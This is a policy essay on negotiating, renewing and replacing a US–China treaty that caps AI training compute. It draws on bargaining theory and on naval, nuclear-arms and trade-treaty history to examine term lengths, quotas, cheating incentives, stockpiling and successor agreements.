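Longer terms can make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two stages. First, two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give way. Then they have to keep the deal they chose. Earlier theorists had argued that states cooperate more readily when they care about the future, because cheating would lose them later benefits. Fearon accepted this for the second stage but showed that caring about the future makes the first stage harder, since states have more reason to hold out for a better deal if it will last.

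Suppose a government could get a five-point larger share of the permitted compute by holding out for a year. The larger share is worth 10 point-years over a two-year term (five points for two years) and 100 over a twenty-year term. If a year without an agreement does the government as much harm as losing 20 point-years, holding out is worthwhile only under the twenty-year term, and only if the chance of success is better than one in five. Discounting later years by 10% a year reduces the two gains to about 9 and 43, which narrows the difference but doesn't remove it.

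In Fearon's model, if the states do not settle at once, the average delay is:

delay = d / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)]

Here d is the yearly difference between the two deals, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly losses from having no agreement. With d = 1, losses of 5 each and a discount rate of 10%, the average delay is one year. If the states care more about the future and discount it at 5%, the average delay is two years. If the rate stays at 10% but both losses double, the delay falls to six months, so governments that see going without an agreement as more harmful because they are frightened of AI should settle faster.

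The model allows only two possible deals, but governments can divide compute in any proportion. When states can offer any compromise and know each other's limits, bargaining models usually predict an immediate agreement. When states are unsure of those limits, long delays can return, because a state can hold out to show that it can manage without a deal. The US and Chinese governments both have reasons to hide how much they need one.

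Fearon also found that states settle sooner, on average, when the gains from cooperating are shorter-lived. This supports short agreements, but only if governments believe that the terms can be revised when they come up for renewal. If they expect the first division of compute to set the pattern for every renewal, they will bargain over it as if it were permanent.

States that think no deal would hold have little reason to bargain seriously, and may sign vague texts instead. The US-China announcements on AI in 2026 fit this pattern, but they would look much the same if the two governments saw no benefit in a cap on training compute.

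### What a growing state cannot promise

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a deal that would give the United States 70 percent of permitted compute and China 30 percent. China expects its chip makers to grow, and in five years it could do well enough without the agreement to demand 40 percent. It might sincerely promise now not to demand more, but nothing would hold it to that promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Foreseeing the demand, the United States might ask for 80 percent now, or refuse the deal and use its lead while it lasts, even if both countries would be better off with the 70–30 division.

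Fearon distinguishes a commitment problem from ordinary haggling over shares. In a commitment problem, a state turns down a deal because it fears how the other will use its added strength, and no division of the gains removes that fear. His model also suggests why an unequal cap would become harder to keep as China grew. The state with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat, but the harm it would suffer from losing the agreement restrains it. As that harm shrinks, the state may break terms it once tolerated.

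A state that expects to become more powerful also has reason to avoid commitments that are hard to escape. Meyer (2010) argues that such a state will often ask for a larger share of the benefits before it joins, or for an easier exit through withdrawal and sunset clauses. A short agreement is therefore partly a concession to the rising state, and a state that expects to decline should want a longer one that is harder to leave.

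### Which state is rising

It isn't clear whether the United States or China would be stronger when an agreement first came up for renewal. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Former US official Chris McGuire, quoted by VOA, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes talks on cooperation harder.

China has made real progress in chips, but its chipmakers' share of the domestic market can overstate it. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that domestic chips had taken more than half of the Chinese market by July. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect a still larger share. American export controls and Beijing's own policies have largely closed that market to imports, so the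 domestic share could rise even if China's total supply grew slowly.

Production is the better measure. The head of Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, told reporters that the company outsells Nvidia in China but cannot make enough chips for its customers there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei recently raised the price of one current chip by 60%, citing scarce components. Huawei plans new generations of chips for 2027 and 2028, each with twice the computing power of the one before. DeepSeek intends to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips, though leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia's.

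In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the American advantage in computing power could either grow or shrink between 2027 and 2030. The commitment problem could therefore come from either side. If the controls worked and Chinese production fell short of expectations, the United States would be the one demanding new terms.

Koremenos expects short terms to work best under roughly this kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty might even help the two governments agree on an early review, since each could expect to be in the stronger position by then, though at least one would be wrong. A short term would also require a smaller commitment from President Trump, who said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

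### Cheating before a known end date

A simple game shows what an end date does to compliance. Each year, states A and B either comply with the cap or cheat, and they receive these points (A's first):

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single year, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Over many years, the two states can keep complying if each threatens to cheat permanently after a violation. Under that threat, a state that cheats gains 2 points in the first year and loses 2 in every year after that.

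Now suppose both states know that the cap will end for good after five years. In year five, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Since they will cheat in year five whatever happens, neither loses anything later by cheating in year four. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so cooperation never starts.

If the parties may renew the cap for another five years, cheating in year five puts those years at risk. Let p be the chance of renewal at the end of each term. A state that complies can expect 5p / (1 − p) further years of cooperation, worth 2 points each, so it gains nothing by cheating if:

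10p / (1 − p) ≥ 2

This holds whenever p, the chance of renewal, is at least one in six, so even doubtful renewal can support compliance. The chance must be higher if one violation brings a lasting advantage. If a forbidden model kept its owner ahead for years and was worth 20 points instead of 2, p would have to be at least two in three.

Real governments would probably not cheat from the first year, even with a fixed end date. Fearon notes that the backward reasoning fails if the game changes slightly, for example if the players are unsure which period will be the last. Good inspections also discourage cheating, because a state that expects to be caught within weeks has less to gain from it. Finke's five-year term, which the parties could extend, would resemble the game with uncertain renewal, but it would become more like the game with a fixed end date if one government made clear that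 it wanted to leave.

### Building up before the deadline

A state can prepare for the end of a cap without breaking it. Under the MIRI draft, a party may keep buying chips for monitored sites and use them to run existing models. When the cap expires, it can use those chips for a training run much larger than the cap allowed. At 40% utilisation, a state with a million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 29 days, while a state with 200,000 would need nearly five months.

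Finke expects developers to use the remaining time to prepare if they are confident that the parties will not renew, and thinks the limits might have to expand to cover that preparation. Companies and campaigners could also organise their lobbying around the deadline. Developers can build a large data centre within a year, so the last year of a term would probably be the most tense.

Each government would see the other's construction and might conclude that the other didn't intend to renew. In the game, this lowers p and so weakens the reason to comply for the rest of the term. A government that wanted to keep the cap might still build because it feared being caught unprepared, and its rival could not easily tell whether it was building for that reason or because it didn't intend to renew.

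Scher and colleagues recognise that existing chips would let a state that broke the agreement move quickly. They write that if the parties decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's models. That is a reasonable choice for an agreement with no end date, but it is considerably more dangerous in one with a fixed term.

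The United States and China already have some experience with short, renewable deals. In Shenzhen they agreed to maintain a trade truce that expires in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Repeated extensions can keep cooperation going for a long time, but they also give both sides regular chances to gain leverage, for example through new chip controls.

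### Equal caps and national quotas

The 70–30 division in the earlier example assumes national quotas, under which each state may use a fixed total of training compute per year. Most published drafts instead set the same cap on each training run for everyone, which leaves governments less to divide and less to renegotiate when power shifts.

An equal cap per run still favours the United States for as long as it has more chips than China. A state with a million H100s at 40% utilisation could complete about 12,600 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year, if inspectors approved them all, while a state with 100,000 could complete 1,260. The first state could try ten times as many ideas, or use its chips to serve ten times as many customers. China might therefore object that the arrangement is unequal in practice.

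Quotas would deal with this directly, but the parties would argue permanently over their shares. If the parties allowed 10^28 FLOP a year in total, five percentage points would allow 500 runs at the MIRI cap. Every change in chip production would give some party a reason to renegotiate the shares, as happened with coffee quotas and, in a different form, with the fixed ratios of the interwar naval treaties. The parties would also have to decide whose quota covered an American company's run in the United Arab Emirates.

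A quota alone would not make training safe either. A state with a quota of 10^27 FLOP could use all of it, a thousand times the MIRI cap, to train one model. An agreement meant to prevent dangerous models therefore needs a cap per run, and it seems wise to add quotas only if China will not sign without them.

### Remedies and whom they favour

The most direct response to a build-up is to limit the number of chips each state may hold. Equal limits would favour China, because the United States would have to give up far more chips. Freezing both stocks would preserve the American advantage. Letting both grow by 10% a year would widen the gap, because a state with a million chips could add 100,000 in the first year, while one with 200,000 could add only 20,000. All these limits would reduce the supply of ordinary AI services, which makes them unpopular with companies in both countries.

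The parties could also stagger their reviews, discussing the cap one year, chip limits the next and inspections the year after. No single review would put the whole agreement in doubt, and states would have less reason to build up before each one. Staggering favours whichever state likes the existing terms, because its rival could never threaten the whole agreement at once. It also makes it harder to trade across issues, such as accepting more inspections in return for more chips.

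Automatic formulas for dividing compute favour the state that is growing, because its share rises without renegotiation. Suppose the parties divided half of all permitted compute equally and half in proportion to chips. If China had 20% of the two countries' chips, it would get 35% of the compute, and if it reached 30% of the chips, it would get 40%. This would ease the commitment problem, because China would have less to demand later. But it would also reward both countries for acquiring chips, which the parties most want to discourage. A formula based on population or economic output would avoid that incentive, though China's share would depend heavily on which of the two was used. Formulas work better for lowering the cap as algorithms improve, because the same cap applies to everyone.

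Side payments can compensate a state for accepting a smaller share, but some forms of payment also strengthen the recipient's bargaining position. If the United States paid China in advanced chips, China would be stronger in the next round of talks, and the United States might have to pay more each time. Tariff cuts or access to approved models would add less to China's training capacity. The United States appears unwilling to offer chips for now. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Whatever the form of payment, paying in instalments gives the recipient a continuing reason to comply.

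The most important choice is probably what happens to the cap if talks fail. If it lapses, the state better prepared for a race, currently the United States, has the advantage. In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement holds out longer and tends to get its way. If the cap stays in force, the state content with the current terms has the advantage, and the other can gain leverage only by giving notice of withdrawal.

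If European Union governments have not agreed on a new long-term budget when the old one ends, the last year's spending ceilings continue until they do. A compute cap that continued in the same way would have no known end date, and states would lose most of their reason to stockpile chips before a review. A rising state would object that its rival could refuse every revision. To address this, the parties could renegotiate the division of chips or benefits on a fixed schedule while keeping the cap on each training run in force throughout.

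## Replacing one agreement with another

Governments that cannot fix a treaty sometimes replace it with a new one on the same subject, called a successor agreement. For a compute cap, the changeover is risky because a gap between the two treaties would give developers time to train models that neither allows.

An amendment changes a treaty's text but keeps the treaty in force, so its members, staff and records stay in place. A replacement ends the old treaty, and each state must consent to the new one. Negotiators tend to choose replacement when they want a different governing body or a different basic bargain. Replacement lets them start afresh, but they may lose anything they forget to carry over.

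The draft by Scher and colleagues blurs the distinction between amending an agreement and replacing it. Its Executive Council can amend even the governance structure, and the amendment binds every party once the United States and China agree. If the two governments presented the same text as a new treaty, every other state could refuse to join, so the two governments would have good reason to call any replacement an amendment. Before joining, other states could ask for a list of changes that only a new treaty could make.

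### When a later treaty ends an earlier one

Under Article 59 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later treaty on the same subject matter and either of these conditions holds:

- The parties intended the later treaty to govern the matter.
- The two treaties are so incompatible that states cannot apply both at the same time.

The parties can also choose only to suspend the earlier treaty, which could then presumably revive if the later one failed.

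The second condition would rarely end a compute cap. Suppose 60 states have capped training at 10^24 FLOP, and all of them then agree to a new treaty with a cap of 10^25. A state can obey both by staying below 10^24, because the new treaty permits larger runs without requiring them. The old cap could therefore survive unless the parties showed that they meant to drop it. The safest method is to state in the new treaty that the old one ends. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided that a 2002 treaty would end on the day New START took effect.

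If only 58 of the 60 states joined the new treaty, Article 59 would not apply, and under Article 30 the old treaty would still govern relations between those 58 and the other two. The 58 could withdraw from the old treaty, but the MIRI draft would require them to surrender or disable their large chip clusters first, even if they were leaving to join a stricter agreement. The drafters could exempt states from this requirement if they move directly to an approved successor treaty.

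When a treaty is replaced, states remain responsible for earlier breaches of it, as they do when they leave one. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that had secretly exceeded the old compute cap would still owe reparation after a new one replaced it.

### Provisional application

If the old agreement ends before the new treaty enters into force, states could apply the new treaty provisionally under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention. The treaty can provide for this, or the negotiating states can agree on it in some other way. Unless they arrange otherwise, a state can stop applying the treaty provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

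Provisional obligations are legally binding. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009 without ratifying it. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, relying on investment protections that Russia had accepted only provisionally. Russia spent years challenging the award in court.

Governments could provisionally apply a successor to a compute cap, to keep inspectors in data centres while legislatures considered the new text. But an American president would need authority from Congress to restrict private training runs. If the law implementing the first cap expired with the treaty, that authority might lapse while the successor was still provisional. Congress could avoid this by keeping the law in force until it had voted on the successor.

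### Naval limits, 1922 to 1938

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It set long-term limits of 525,000 tons of battleships each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The ratio between the three largest navies was 5:5:3. The treaty also limited the size of each ship, but navies could build as many cruisers of up to 10,000 tons as they liked, and competition soon moved to cruisers.

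The London treaty of 1930 supplemented the Washington treaty and left it in force. The United States, Britain and Japan accepted total limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, while France and Italy did not join that part. Japan got equality in submarines but only about 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers. Its naval staff had wanted 70%, and the decision to sign caused a political crisis in Tokyo.

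The Washington treaty was due to run until at least 31 December 1936. Any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so on 29 December 1934, just in time for the treaty to end on the earliest date allowed. Finke places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty lasted less than 15 years.

The 1936 naval treaty was weaker than the one it replaced. At a conference in London, Japan demanded equal total tonnage and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. The United States, Britain and France then signed a treaty that set no ratios between their fleets but limited the size and guns of individual ships and required advance notice of construction. It took effect in July 1937, seven months after the old limits expired. Britain had begun building two battleships on the first day of that gap. Japan ignored the new limits and built battleships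 of more than 60,000 tons. In 1938 the three parties raised their own limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

Finke cites the relative success of the Washington treaty as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause when no outsider can catch up. The treaty had no such clause and held for its full term. But Japan could end it when the term ended, and wanted to because it faced renewal on the same ratio. This supports the case against national quotas for compute. Limits on individual ships, which resemble an equal cap on each training run, were easier to renew, but the parties had to loosen them only about 18 months after the ratios ended because one major navy did not comply.

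### Nuclear limits, 1972 to 2026

The United States and first the Soviet Union, then Russia, made six agreements to limit their long-range nuclear weapons:

| Agreement and year signed | Main limit for each side | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | No additional missile launchers, with some exceptions | Expired 1977 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Never in force |
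| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads | In force 1994, expired 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | 3,500 warheads | Never in force |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 2,200 deployed warheads | In force 2003, replaced 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads | In force 2011, expired 2026 |

The SALT I interim agreement expired in October 1977, before its successor was ready. The United States and the Soviet Union announced separately that they would continue to respect its limits. They signed SALT II in 1979, but President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the unratified treaty and broadly did so, though each accused the other of violations. The United States deliberately exceeded one of the treaty's limits in November 1986.

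The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II without ratifying it, which preserved ceilings but did not produce cuts. The Soviet Union never removed the roughly 250 launchers and bombers that the treaty would have required it to give up. No treaty in force limited either side's long-range arsenal from October 1977 until START I took effect in December 1994, although the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes New START's expiry as the end of more than five decades of binding limits.

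Informal restraint worked tolerably well because the United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to count each other's missile silos, submarines and bombers. Satellites cannot be used to count the operations in a training run, so two governments that merely promised to observe an expired compute cap would have to trust each other much more than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1977, unless inspectors stayed in place.

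#### Overlap and gap

START II failed because Russia's parliament tied it to the treaty on missile defences. The US Senate approved START II in 1996, and Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 on conditions the Senate never met. Russia abandoned it when the United States left the missile-defence treaty. But START I was still in force, so its limits and inspections continued. START I's overlap with the Moscow Treaty was just as useful, because the Moscow Treaty had no inspections of its own. The two operated side by side, although Finke presents the Moscow Treaty as START I's replacement.

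That protection ended when START I expired on 5 December 2009. The two governments could have extended it for five years but chose to negotiate a replacement, which they did not sign until April 2010. They promised to continue in the spirit of START, but inspections did not resume until April 2011, two months after New START took effect. American monitors left the missile factory at Votkinsk, where they had watched the gates since 1988, and did not return under New START.

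The gap between the two treaties lasted 14 months and did little visible harm, since neither side could transform its arsenal that quickly. A gap that long between compute agreements would be much riskier. In 14 months, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 1,500 times the MIRI cap.

#### The end of New START

New START allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used it in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. The US Senate did not have to vote, because it had approved the option in 2010. An agreement capping compute could include several such options, so that a legislature would not have to rush to approve a successor before the agreement expired.

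The inspections had already ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, the Los Angeles Times reported. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, saying it could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its NATO allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. It also stopped the required data exchanges. Both sides said they still respected the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), but neither could check the other's claim on site.

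President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. A Kremlin spokesman dismissed reports of an informal six-month arrangement, saying it was hard to imagine an informal extension in this field. However, the United States and the Soviet Union had made one in 1977.

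The United States objected partly to the number of parties. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate in 2026, Fox News reported. He also objected that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia answered that a wider agreement should include Britain and France. China, whose arsenal is much smaller but still growing, had refused to take part.

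Six months after the expiry, Russia and the United States were still not discussing a replacement, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. The first sign of progress came in Shenzhen on 19 November, when the Chinese, Russian and American presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation in the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua.

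The declaration contains no limits or steps towards them, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. One hopeful detail in the same article is that Xi, in a statement before the meeting, did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would join arms control talks. But Trump said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and that doing so would be hard for him.

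Including China is reasonable, since its arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. But the United States could have accepted Putin's offer while it pursued a wider treaty. Parties to a two-country compute cap could face the same choice if a third country became a leading AI developer. They would do better to keep the cap in force while negotiating with the third country.

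### From GATT to the World Trade Organization

Trade negotiators managed the transition from one agreement to another much better. GATT, the agreement on trade in goods, began in 1948 as a provisional arrangement among 23 governments. They expected an International Trade Organization to take over, but the US Congress never approved it, so GATT's members applied their agreement provisionally for 47 years.

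In 1994, GATT's members signed the Marrakesh Agreement, which created the WTO. Scher and colleagues cite it as an example of one treaty replacing another. The WTO took over GATT's rules on goods and added agreements on services, intellectual property and other subjects. Many developing countries disliked some of these additions. They could have refused them if GATT had been amended instead, because most amendments bound only the members that accepted them, and changes to the most basic provisions required unanimity.

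The United States and the European Community pushed other countries to join the WTO by joining it themselves and withdrawing from the old GATT. Any government could withdraw on 60 days' notice because GATT applied only provisionally. A country that stayed in GATT without joining the WTO would have lost its treaty right to favourable treatment in the world's two largest markets. The WTO opened in January 1995 with 76 members and had more than 110 a year later. GATT's members had agreed to let the two treaties overlap for that year, and they ended the old one afterwards.

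The United States and China could use the same method to move other states from a weak compute agreement to a strict one, by offering chips and access to models only under the new treaty. This would probably work on states that import their chips, but it would not work on either of the two leading countries. Countries left in the old GATT could still trade and harmed nobody by doing so, but a country left in an old compute agreement might keep its chips after the inspectors had moved to the new one. The two governments should therefore leave the old agreement only when the remaining states have joined the new one or their chips are under other controls.

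### What has to carry over

The WTO's founders also settled many practical questions in advance. GATT's secretariat became the WTO's, disputes already under way continued under the old procedure, and existing waivers remained valid until they expired. A compute agreement would need similar provisions for more sensitive material:

| What carries over | Risk if the new treaty omits it | Possible provision |
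|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Inspectors have to count every chip again | The new body adopts the old register and checks a sample |
| Inspection rights | Owners refuse entry and remove monitoring equipment | Old rights last until the new inspectors have access |
| Confidential data | Governments keep copies after the duty of secrecy ends | Secrecy duties outlast the old treaty |
| Staff | Experienced inspectors lose their jobs and legal protection | The new body takes over contracts and lists of approved inspectors |
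| Pending disputes | An accused state claims that the case has lapsed | The old procedure finishes cases already begun |
| Permissions to train | An approved run loses its legal basis halfway through | Permissions continue for a fixed period unless the new body objects |

The registers matter most because they depend on an unbroken record of where each chip has been, which inspectors cannot easily rebuild. In June 2022 Iran removed surveillance cameras that the IAEA had used to monitor its production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The agency later said it had lost the continuous knowledge it needed to establish how many centrifuges Iran had made. Even a small gap in a chip register would matter. If a register covered 10 million H100-equivalents and owners could hide 0.1% of them, those 10,000 chips could reach the MIRI cap in about three days.

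Inspection rights can also remain in force without giving inspectors access. The UN body that had been disarming Iraq withdrew its inspectors in December 1998. A year later the Security Council replaced it with a new body, which inherited its archives and legal rights, but Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002. Keeping monitoring equipment in place during a changeover is therefore more useful than having a right to reinstall it.

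Confidential data is a problem when one agreement replaces another, because governments can't be made to forget what they have learned. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have copies of all the technical body's files when the agreement ended, perhaps including the identities of whistleblowers. Article IX would also have each state collect reports of accidental discoveries in banned areas of research. If a successor agreement lifted the research ban without setting rules for those reports, a government could give its companies discoveries made by a rival or by its own scientists. The old treaty should specify who may keep such files and who must destroy them.

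A successor agreement needs transition rules even for minor provisions. For example, the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory. If a successor took effect in July, a state that had already received 20 that year might claim that it didn't have to accept more until January, while its rival might argue that the count had restarted.

### New governments and new states

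A treaty binds a state, so it stays in force when the government changes. Iran remained a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the 1979 revolution, and later governments argued over its obligations as a member. A new Chinese or American leader who disliked a treaty capping compute would need to use the treaty's exit procedure or break it.

The law is less settled when a state breaks up. Article 73 of the Vienna Convention leaves state succession open. Under a separate 1978 convention, each state that emerges would generally remain bound by the former state's treaties, but former colonies would not be bound by those of the colonial power. Few states have joined that convention, and neither the United States nor China has.

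The Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991 and dissolved five months later, before the treaty had taken effect. Its long-range nuclear weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. If Russia alone had inherited the treaty, missiles in the other three states would have been outside the treaty's limits and inspections. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, the four states agreed with the United States to take over the Soviet obligations jointly. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

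Ukraine hesitated for more than two years before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while it sought compensation and security promises. It joined on 5 December 1994, and START I took effect the same day. The United States, Britain and Russia assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that assurance in 2014, so any future state in Ukraine's position will probably ask for more than Ukraine received.

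A compute agreement could prepare for the breakup of a party by attaching duties to the chips, so that each new state would have to keep the monitored data centres on its territory open to inspectors while it decided whether to join. The parties would still have to persuade each new state to accept this, because the old state's consent might not bind it. They should also specify what would happen to the old state's seat on the governing council. Russia took over the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council without an amendment to the Charter, mainly because no government formally objected.

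### MIRI's staged path

Replacement need not follow a failure. It could also be a planned way to strengthen an agreement. Appendix C of the paper by Scher and colleagues describes six stages between the present and the safe development of superintelligence. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin to track chips.
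2. Their officials set up secure communication channels. The two governments exchange confidential reports each year on important AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centres, and notify each other before training runs above an agreed size.
3. They negotiate the cap, the rules on chips and the research restrictions, and test methods of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, including the cap of 10^24 FLOP.
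5. Governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse and economic disruption.
6. They put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence to be built safely.

The first two stages would probably be political commitments. Article 59 covers only treaties, so the two governments could replace these commitments by announcing the change. The incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they have not exchanged the reports or training notices that would make it useful for enforcing a cap.

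If the early reports became part of a binding register, a government that had understated how many chips it had in the second stage would have to admit it in the fourth or lie again, this time in breach of a treaty. A short amnesty for corrections would give it a reason to tell the truth. The amnesty should end before inspections begin, so that a government could not wait to see what the inspectors found before correcting its report.

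The appendix gives no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next. The third stage's title includes the word "limits", but its main bullet point provides only for discussions and negotiations, so developers could apparently train models of any size until the fourth. If the first three stages took three years, and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, or 10^27 FLOP if the compute needed fell tenfold each year. Scher and colleagues accept that models at the cap would be more capable by the time the agreement took effect. The negotiators would therefore have to recalculate the cap just before then, when companies would have the most to lose from a lower figure.

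### Whether weak agreements lead to stronger ones

Scher and colleagues expect each stage to reinforce the next. The ozone treaties are the best evidence for this. In 1985 states promised to do research, and in 1990 they decided to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The first agreement gave them a shared body of evidence and a regular meeting at which to act on it. The nuclear agreements also became stricter, from SALT's freeze on launchers in 1972 to detailed inspections under START I, but some of that progress came from the end of the Cold War rather than from SALT.

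Other early agreements relieved the pressure for stronger ones. The 1963 test-ban treaty ended atmospheric tests by its main parties, which ended the public alarm about fallout that had driven the campaign for a ban. Testing continued underground, and the United States carried out roughly two-thirds of its thousand or so nuclear tests after signing. A treaty banning all tests is still not in force. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads per missile, and both sides added thousands of warheads within its limits.

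Exceptions in a provisional agreement can last for decades too. GATT's members assumed the arrangement would be temporary, so they let each other keep certain older laws that conflicted with the new rules. One was the American requirement that ships carrying goods between American ports be built in the United States. When the WTO replaced GATT, the United States secured an exemption for that law, which remains in place.

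Transparency measures seem less likely than a loose cap to become entrenched. Few companies would profit from a duty to report training runs, so few would lobby to keep it as the final arrangement. But a cap of 10^27 FLOP could encourage companies to build data centres and business plans around runs just below it, and they would then oppose a reduction to 10^24.

Weak measures can still give governments an excuse for delay. A president could cite an incident channel and a yearly exchange of reports as proof that the two countries were managing the danger. To guard against this, the second-stage agreement could set a date when a temporary limit would begin automatically unless both governments had accepted a permanent one. The temporary limit could be the size of the largest training run either country had already reported. This would stop growth without requiring anyone to train smaller models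 than before, though China might object that it protected the American lead.

Finke's plan would avoid the waiting period by imposing a cap before settling the terms for relaxing it. That order is safer if a dangerous model could appear within a few years, but governments would have to accept the hardest obligation before they had tested the inspections. The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, so they are more likely to start with something close to MIRI's first stage. They could still shorten the wait by testing inspection methods at a few volunteer data centres now, without settling the size of the cap.
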